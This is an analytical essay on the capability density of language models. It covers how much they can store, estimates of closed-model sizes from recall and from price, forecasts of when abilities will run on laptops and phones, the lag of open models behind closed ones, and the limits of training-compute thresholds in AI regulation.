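Training text probably explains much of the shortfall. A fact has to appear many times before a model stores it reliably, and worthless text interferes with this. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would hold 1.35 billion bits, or about 170 MB. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold. More repetition also helped.

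Li's results also suggest that models recall a fact better when more texts repeat it. For the most prominent places and institutions in his test, models got the name right 73 percent of the time but the founding year only 47 percent. Many texts mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened.

A developer who selected, labelled and repeated rare facts might therefore raise recall without adding parameters. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, may be an example. It scored 75 on Li's test, the score his line gives for a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. These gains could not continue past the storage limit, wherever it is. Open models as a group haven't made such gains over the past three years.

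### Estimating the size of closed models

Li also used his fitted line in reverse to estimate the undisclosed sizes of closed models from their scores. The April version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan corrected two problems and got 1.5 trillion, with a 90 percent range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

The larger problem was in the scoring. The April version gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A small model that got 10 of a tier's 200 questions right, got 170 wrong and declined 20 would score (10 − 170) ÷ 200, or −80 percent. According to the paper, negative tier scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This floor helps small models most, because they guess often. According to Sturgeon and Chan, removing it lowered the average score from about 5 to −39 for models below 1 billion parameters, and from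 57 to 51 for models above 500 billion.

The floor therefore compressed the scores for the whole range of sizes into about 50 points instead of 90, so each point represented a larger difference in size. A score 10 points higher implied 4.8 times as many parameters with the floor, compared with 2.3 times without it. The strongest closed models score above nearly all the open models used to fit the line, so estimating their sizes meant extending the line, which increased the error.

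The other problem was that Sturgeon and Chan found 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous, including a quarter of those about researchers, where several people shared a name. For a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Under the April scoring, a model that gave a different but defensible answer to such a question lost a point.

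In the revised paper, Li credits the two reviewers and stops penalising wrong answers. Tier scores then can't be negative, so the floor has no effect. He also removes 89 ambiguous or incorrect questions, which changes the estimates for closed models by less than 5 percent. The table compares the three sets of estimates, in trillions of parameters.

| Model | Actual size | Li, April | Sturgeon and Chan | Li, revised |
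|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | undisclosed | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both corrections estimate size fairly well for the models whose size is public, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of three. In Li's favour, penalising wrong answers without a floor fits the open models less well (it explains 83 percent of the variation instead of 91). But his new scoring rewards guessing. SmolLM2 360M, a tiny model, scored 18 percent on tier 7, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and had reasoning switched on. Most of the tiny model's correct answers must have been lucky guesses.

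The new scoring also makes cautious models look small. It estimates Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and the older Opus 4.6 at over a trillion, mainly because the newer model declines to answer more often. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower limits. His range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan regard their own estimate of 1.5 trillion as a sign that the method is unreliable.

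### Estimates from price and speed

An older approach estimates a model's size from its price and speed. Hardware limits how fast a model of a given size can generate text, and the price presumably covers the cost of the hardware, so a fast, cheap model is unlikely to be very large. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* describes how Epoch AI applied this to GPT-4o, which wrote 100 to 150 tokens per second at $10 per million tokens, and concluded that it was much smaller than the original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives a guess of about 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote 60 tokens per second at $15 per million.

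Price and factual recall don't measure quite the same size. Speed and running costs depend mostly on active parameters, whereas recall depends on total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore look small by its price and large by its knowledge, and both estimates can be right. Price also includes a profit margin that outsiders can't see. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, found that among models whose size is public, larger ones tend to cost more, but this tendency is better for ranking models than for counting their parameters.

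The two approaches sometimes agree on the direction of a change. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* reports that OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, and describes GPT-5.5 as the company's first step up in pretraining since GPT-4.5. Li's revised estimates are 1.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.4 and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is probably the larger model, but its estimated size more than quadrupled while its price only doubled.

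Li says estimates based on price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more. His own range covers a factor of about three in each direction, so he suggests combining the methods. A forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, takes a third approach. It estimates roughly 10 trillion total parameters for 2026 models from the memory and speed of the chips that run them, the computation available for training, and scaling laws. Estimates for leading models range from about one trillion to ten trillion parameters, so dividing a closed model's score by its estimated size gives a score per parameter that could be wrong by a factor of several.

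### Looking facts up instead

A model doesn't need to store a fact that it can look up. English Wikipedia contained about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, according to Allen-Zhu and Li, or roughly 27 GB of plain text. That fits on an ordinary laptop, and anyone can update it without retraining a model. A small model that reasons well could search this text, or the web, and use its limited parameters for skills. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues, who found that models were unreliable on less popular facts and that retrieval (fetching relevant text for the model to read) worked when their stored knowledge failed.

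The extra computation is modest, since a page of 2,000 words is about 2,700 tokens, a third of what Qwen3.8 27B writes when it reasons about a hard science question. On an iPhone, though, the one-bit 27B model with a 16-bit cache has room for little more than four such pages.

A model also has to recognise when it needs to search, and models differ widely in this. When Google's smaller Gemma models did not answer a question in tiers 5 to 7 correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97 percent of the time and declined to answer the rest of the time. Anthropic's Claude models gave a wrong answer in about 11 percent of such cases.

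A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a 27-billion-parameter model answers 47 percent of Li's questions from memory, and a search finds the right answer 80 percent of the time:

- If the model searches for 90 percent of the facts it lacks, its score is 47 + 53 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 85, higher than GPT-5.5 gets from memory.
- If it searches for 10 percent of them, its score is 47 + 53 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 51, which the line gives for a model of about 50 billion parameters.

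A developer can avoid the problem by making the model search every time, but this uses time and computation on questions it could already answer.

Search can also return wrong answers. When Li checked obscure Wikidata entries against the web, about 95 percent of founding years matched, but only half of film screenwriters and a quarter of company headquarters did, mostly because companies had moved. Ambiguous names also cause errors, since "Madonna and Child" is the title of dozens of paintings. A larger model with more background knowledge might notice that a result looks out of date or concerns the wrong painting.

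Search may be least able to replace the facts a model needs to decide what to look up. For example, an error message may come from a known fault in a software library, but a model with no stored information about the fault may search for the wrong thing or not search at all. Missing knowledge of this kind may partly explain why Qwen3.8 27B did so much worse than GLM-5.2 in research-level physics, though weaker reasoning could produce the same gap. Repeating the test with the same search tool for both models would help separate the two explanations, because a gap caused only by missing facts should shrink.

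## Using efficiency trends in forecasts

Small models keep catching up with older, larger ones on tests of reasoning and coding, and forecasters use the speed of this to predict what will run on a laptop or a phone in a year or two. If the highest capability density (the size a reference model would need for a given score, divided by the model's actual size) doubles every 3.5 months, the size needed for a fixed level of ability halves every 3.5 months:

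size needed later = size needed now ÷ 2^(months ÷ 3.5)

Alibaba released Qwen3 32B, which has 32.8 billion parameters, on 28 April 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 32B*. Early December 2026 is 19 months later, or 5.5 halvings, so by the formula a model 1/45 the size should now perform as well. That model would have about 0.7 billion parameters and take up less than half a gigabyte at 4 bits per weight.

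### Testing the forecast on Qwen3 32B

The table compares Qwen3 32B with three small models on the same tests, two from Alibaba and one from the Chinese lab OpenBMB. Epoch AI lists Qwen3 32B's results on two sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Its score on version 4 of the Artificial Analysis index comes from Design for Online's *Qwen*, a page that republishes Artificial Analysis' data.

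| | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3.5 4B | MiniCPM5 2B | Qwen3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2025 | March 2026 | autumn 2026 | March 2026 |
| Parameters | 32.8 billion | 4 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Size the formula gives for that date | – | 4.4 billion | about 1.2 billion | 4.4 billion |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.8 | 79.1 | 70.8 | 42.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.8 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 11.9 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4 | 16.5 | 27 | 23 | 10.5 |

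Qwen3.5 4B is almost exactly the size the formula gives for its release date. Qwen reports that it scores within a point of the older model on MMLU-Pro and much higher on GPQA Diamond.

MiniCPM5 2B is about twice as large as the efficiency trend predicts. According to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B*, the model beats Qwen3 32B on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest (86.5 against 73). But it is nine points behind on both MMLU-Pro, which requires more stored knowledge, and SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

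The smallest model in the table, Qwen3.5 0.8B, does far worse. Qwen reports that it scores 11.9 on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would earn 25. Kaitchup's *This Week in Open Models* (2026) suggests that this test is too difficult for models of that size. The MMLU-Pro result is easier to interpret, with a score of 42.3 compared with 79.8 for Qwen3.5 4B. Since the 0.8B model dates from March, it is not quite a fair test of a forecast for December. To be on trend, a new model of the same size would have to do about as well in December as Qwen3.5 4B did in March, a gain of 37 points in nine months.

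The index gives a more favourable result. In May 2026 MiniCPM5-1B, with 1.08 billion parameters, scored 17.9, more than Qwen3 32B, when the formula still predicted that matching the larger model would take 2.5 billion. But according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), the model declined to answer the vast majority of questions on a factual test that penalises wrong answers. Models of similar size guessed and lost many points. Scores this low also separate models poorly. In March, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 18 on the index, ahead of the 32B model from the same family.

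OpenBMB's results also need some caution because the lab's founders, Tsinghua University's language group and ModelBest, proposed the Densing Law. The models that come closest to confirming the law therefore come from its proponents.

Published results for even smaller models also fall short of the formula. In November 2026 an Alibaba team released MNN-Pocket-0.3B, a model for phones and smart glasses. The formula predicts that it should match a model of about 12 billion parameters from April 2025. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) claims that the model beats others of similar size, and several 0.5-billion-parameter models at following instructions. The team would probably have reported it if the model had matched one 40 times its size.

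How much models have shrunk since April 2025 therefore depends on the test. The formula predicts a factor of 45. The smallest models mentioned above that match Qwen3 32B are smaller by a factor of about 30 on the index, 13 on GPQA Diamond and 8 on MMLU-Pro. If the smallest match on MMLU-Pro still has 4 billion parameters, the size needed has halved about every six months since April 2025. The three measured factors are lower limits, because someone may have released a smaller model that does as well.

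### Choosing the starting model, and where the trend must stop

The formula works only if the starting model is already among the densest of its time, and Qwen3 32B may not have been. In Epoch AI's table, which uses an older version of the index, Qwen3 32B scored 44, while the 14-billion-parameter model Alibaba released on the same day scored 45. Starting from the smaller model would give 0.3 billion parameters for December 2026 and make the forecast look worse. On GPQA Diamond, the 32B model was ahead by nearly seven points, so it is a reasonable starting point for that benchmark.

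A forecast that starts from a large model of ordinary density can come true almost immediately. At a 2026 conference, Ahmad Osman, the founder of Osmantic, predicted that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) links the forecast to the Densing Law. This is consistent with the law's halving rate, since shrinking 753 billion parameters to 27 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or 17 months. But Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the index by August, two months after GLM-5.2 had taken the lead among open models. By that standard Osman's forecast was much too cautious, though nobody has yet met it on research-level physics, where the small model is still far behind.

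The trend also can't continue for long. The formula implies that a model with about 227,000 parameters would match Qwen3 32B by April 2030. Qwen3's vocabulary contains about 151,000 tokens, so that model would have about 1.5 parameters per token. Progress must slow well before then. Factual recall will probably reach a limit sooner than skills, since recall of obscure facts has hardly improved at a fixed size.

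### Why price and training compute fall at other rates

Several other measurements track how quickly the resources needed for a fixed level of performance decrease. The table shows each one converted to a yearly rate so that they can be compared.

| What falls | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed for a score on five tests | February 2023 to April 2025 | 11-fold |
| Price of text at the level of GPT-3.5 | December 2022 to August 2024 | 29-fold |
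| Price of a given benchmark result, frontier models | recent years, to 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Price per token at equal performance | April 2023 to March 2025 | at least 3-fold |
| Training computation for a fixed performance | 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold |

The GPT-3.5 figure comes from Xiao and colleagues, who found a 267-fold fall in price and attributed it to rising density. Density would explain a factor of about 50 over those 20 months. The remaining factor of 5 must have other causes, such as better chips, servers that handle more users at once, and competition. GPT-3.5 had few rivals at the end of 2022, so OpenAI's price may have included a large profit margin that later competitors didn't have.

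*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses price records from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI and finds that prices fell more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It attributes the fall to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI reports a fall of more than tenfold over two years, which varied across tasks. The GPT-3.5 figure is probably too fast for forecasts because it tracks one early, easily matched level of ability during a period of new competition.

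The training computation needed for a given performance falls more slowly than model size. The last row of the table comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who estimated in 2024 that this computation halved about every eight months. The decline is slower partly because developers can raise density by training small models for longer, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, and this saves no training computation. MNN-Pocket is a more extreme case. It was trained on 4.1 trillion tokens, or nearly 14,000 per parameter, which is about seven times as many per parameter as Llama 3 8B.

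Reasoning has also made training computation harder to interpret. A developer can now match an older model's score with less training if the new model writes more text before it answers, which shifts computation from the developer to the user. Reasoning also complicates forecasts based on parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) counted about 240 million tokens for the 4B model on a full run of the index and 390 million for the 2B model. The 2B model has half the parameters but used only about 19 percent fewer operations, and it scored 16 points to the 4B model's 27.

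### How far local and open models lag

Epoch AI directly measures the delay between a frontier model's release and when an equally good open model can run on one high-end gaming card. It found a lag of 6 to 12 months in data up to August 2025. This measurement doesn't require knowing the frontier model's size.

The lag can serve as a check on the Densing Law when there is an estimate of the larger model's size. Epoch AI guessed in 2024 that GPT-4o, released that May, had about 200 billion parameters. Under the law, a model with 33 billion parameters should have matched it after 2.6 halvings, or nine months. Among the models of up to 33 billion parameters in Epoch AI's table, one passed GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond after about six months and one equalled it on MMLU-Pro after eight. Matching it on LMArena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, took ten months. These results agree well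 with the law, but they are a weak test because the guess of 200 billion could be off by a factor of two, which would move the predicted date by 3.5 months in either direction.

The lag seems to have stayed in this range. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B scored as high as GPT-5 (medium reasoning), released eight months earlier. The small model did better on agent tasks but worse on the factual test that penalises wrong answers, scoring −42 to GPT-5's −10. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be somewhat longer.

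Revisions make the main Artificial Analysis index unsuitable for measuring a lag over several years. For his comparison of open and closed models, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. He looked up when a public closed model first reached each open model's score:

| Open model | Score | Lag when its weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
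|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 337 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 323 | 175 days | 177 days |

The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's lag rose from 64 to 93 days in a month even though the model had not changed. Earlier flagship models had similar lags at release, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

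Epoch AI, using its own index, estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The choice of tests makes a larger difference than the choice of index. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A larger gap on private tests would be expected if developers of open models train more on material that resembles public tests. The public and private tests also differ in subject, so this may not fully explain the difference.

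Some open models are also too large to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), and would take up about 1.5 TB even at 4 bits per weight. Its three-month lag therefore applies to companies with servers, while everyone else faces the longer lag of models that fit on a single graphics card.

### Whether frontier models are shrinking

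People who expect density to drive progress can point to the period after GPT-4. Parameter counts had grown from 117 million for GPT-1 to 175 billion for GPT-3 and a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in December 2024, argued that the trend had then reversed, and that leading models were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4. He gave several reasons:

- Demand for AI products had exploded, so the cost of answering users mattered more, and labs trained smaller models on more text.
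- Labs had switched to DeepMind's revised scaling laws, which favour smaller models.
- Reasoning models write many tokens per answer, and a small model writes them more cheaply.
- Labs had begun to train on text that other models had written, which lets them put more computation into each training token without a larger model.

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. The change in scaling laws could happen only once, and he thought demand would grow more slowly than it had after GPT-4. Better chips would also favour larger models, because a larger model gains more from a bigger computing budget. He gave about an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4.

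People outside the labs can't check this well for closed models, because size estimates based on factual recall could be wrong by a factor of three. Open models have clearly grown. Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, was among the best open models in July 2024, and two years later Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion (Shen 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

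However, many leading open models have shrunk in active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so all 405 billion of its parameters are active. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion, DeepSeek V4 Pro 49 billion, and Amazon's Ergo 55 billion out of 1.1 trillion. The largest total parameter counts rose about sevenfold in two years, while these three models need a seventh to a tenth as many operations per token as Llama 3.1 405B. Both sides can therefore cite the same models, depending on whether they count total or active parameters.

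Statements from the labs can also be weak evidence about parameter counts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, the news site Decrypt reported. That supports the view that more compute and investment still improve results. But a lab can use more compute for longer training, reinforcement learning or experiments without making the model larger.

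### Efficiency gains in large models

A more useful test of whether density can replace scale is whether better training methods help small models more than large ones. Alibaba publishes models at many sizes, so its families allow a rough check. Here are index scores from spring 2026 for two generations, using the updated version of Qwen3 where there was one:

| Size in Qwen3 and in Qwen3.5 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 | Gain |
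|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 billion | 6.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 1.7 and 2 billion | 13 (estimate) | 16 | 3 |
| 4 and 4 billion | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| 8 and 9 billion | 17 | 32 | 15 |
| 235 and 397 billion | 30 | 45 | 15 |

The larger models gained at least as much as the small ones. The two smallest hardly improved, which helps explain why the forecast for a 0.7-billion-parameter model did so badly. The index may understate how much the smallest models can improve, because most of its tasks are far too hard for them and real progress adds few points to their scores. The models in the largest pair differ in size, so part of that gain may come from the extra parameters.

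Better methods have raised the scores of both mid-sized and large models, but the gap between them has stayed about the same. The original 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 3.5 points more than Qwen3 32B. In the next generation, the 397-billion-parameter model scored 3 points more than the 27B one, and in August 2026 Qwen3.8 Max scored 4 more than Qwen3.8 27B. These are only three pairs, and the ratio of sizes varied, but a steady gap is what one would expect if gains in density multiply the returns to scale.

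These figures still support an argument for density, because in the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 to 27 billion parameters added 26 points and going from 27 to 397 billion added only 3. For many users, 3 points are not worth a model 15 times as large. The developers of the strongest models evidently think such gains are worth the size, and *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more costly models. The best available ability can become more expensive even while the price of a given level of ability falls every year.

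Erdil expects cost to limit growth eventually. He calculated that labs could serve a 100-trillion-parameter model on 2024 hardware at about $3,000 per million output tokens. At that price, he thought customers would mostly do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

### When an ability becomes cheap or runs locally

For someone who wants to predict when an ability will run on ordinary hardware, the measured lags are a better starting point than the formula. They need no estimate of a closed model's size, and they already include every kind of improvement. Suppose that an ability appears for the first time in a closed model in December 2026:

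- Open weights should match it on public tests after about two to six months, and on private tests after eight to ten.
- A model for one gaming card should match it after 6 to 12 months, so between June and December 2027, and somewhat later if the benchmark flatters small models.
- For a phone, the model has to shrink further. Going from 27 billion to 6 billion parameters, which take up about 4 GB at 4-bit precision, requires 2.2 more halvings. That takes 8 months if size halves every 3.5 months and 14 months at the slower rate for MMLU-Pro.

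Low-precision storage can shorten the last step. PrismML's one-bit models already put 27 billion parameters on an iPhone, with some loss of ability. But developers can make this gain only once, because each weight they keep takes up at least about one bit. A forecaster who extends both the density trend and the recent fall in bits per weight will predict progress that can't happen.

These dates apply to skills such as coding, mathematics and following instructions. A forecast for an ability that depends on obscure facts should assume almost no shrinkage, unless the model can look up the facts. Long agent tasks are in between. MiniCPM5 2B solves 46.4 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the other models of its size in OpenBMB's comparison solve 6 percent or fewer. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solves only 14.4 percent, half as many as Qwen3.5 4B.

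Prices are simpler to forecast. If they keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a task that costs $10 today will cost $1 to $2 in a year and 10 to 40 cents in two. This applies to work that an older model could already do, at a fixed level of quality. Customers who always buy the newest model may not see their bills fall.

### Rules that classify models by training compute

Some laws use training computation as a sign of how dangerous a model might be. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds that threshold, at about 4 × 10²⁵. Llama 3 8B used 7 × 10²³, and MNN-Pocket used about 7 × 10²¹ before post-training.

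As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold lets more capable models go unregulated. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, then in a little over two years 10²⁴ operations will be enough to match a model that takes 10²⁵ to train today. Regulators could lower the threshold at the same rate to keep the same abilities in scope. Starting from 10²⁵, it would fall to about 1.6 × 10²³ after four years, less than a quarter of the computation Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. The rule would then cover many small developers whose models nobody worries about today.

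Training computation also doesn't capture improvements made after the main training run. Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, and longer reasoning can raise a model's score without further training. A small model that learned from a large one gains some of its ability, but the small model's total may not include the computation used to train the large one.

A compute threshold can still be useful. Labs have used efficiency gains to build better large models as well as smaller ones, so the first model with a new ability is likely to come from one of the largest training runs, and a threshold can identify it before anyone has tested it. It works less well for later models. Based on the lags above, regulators would have less than a year between the first model with a dangerous skill and an open model that scores about the same, runs on a gaming card and may have used far less training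 compute than the threshold. To cover those later models, a rule would have to rely on tests of what a model can do.
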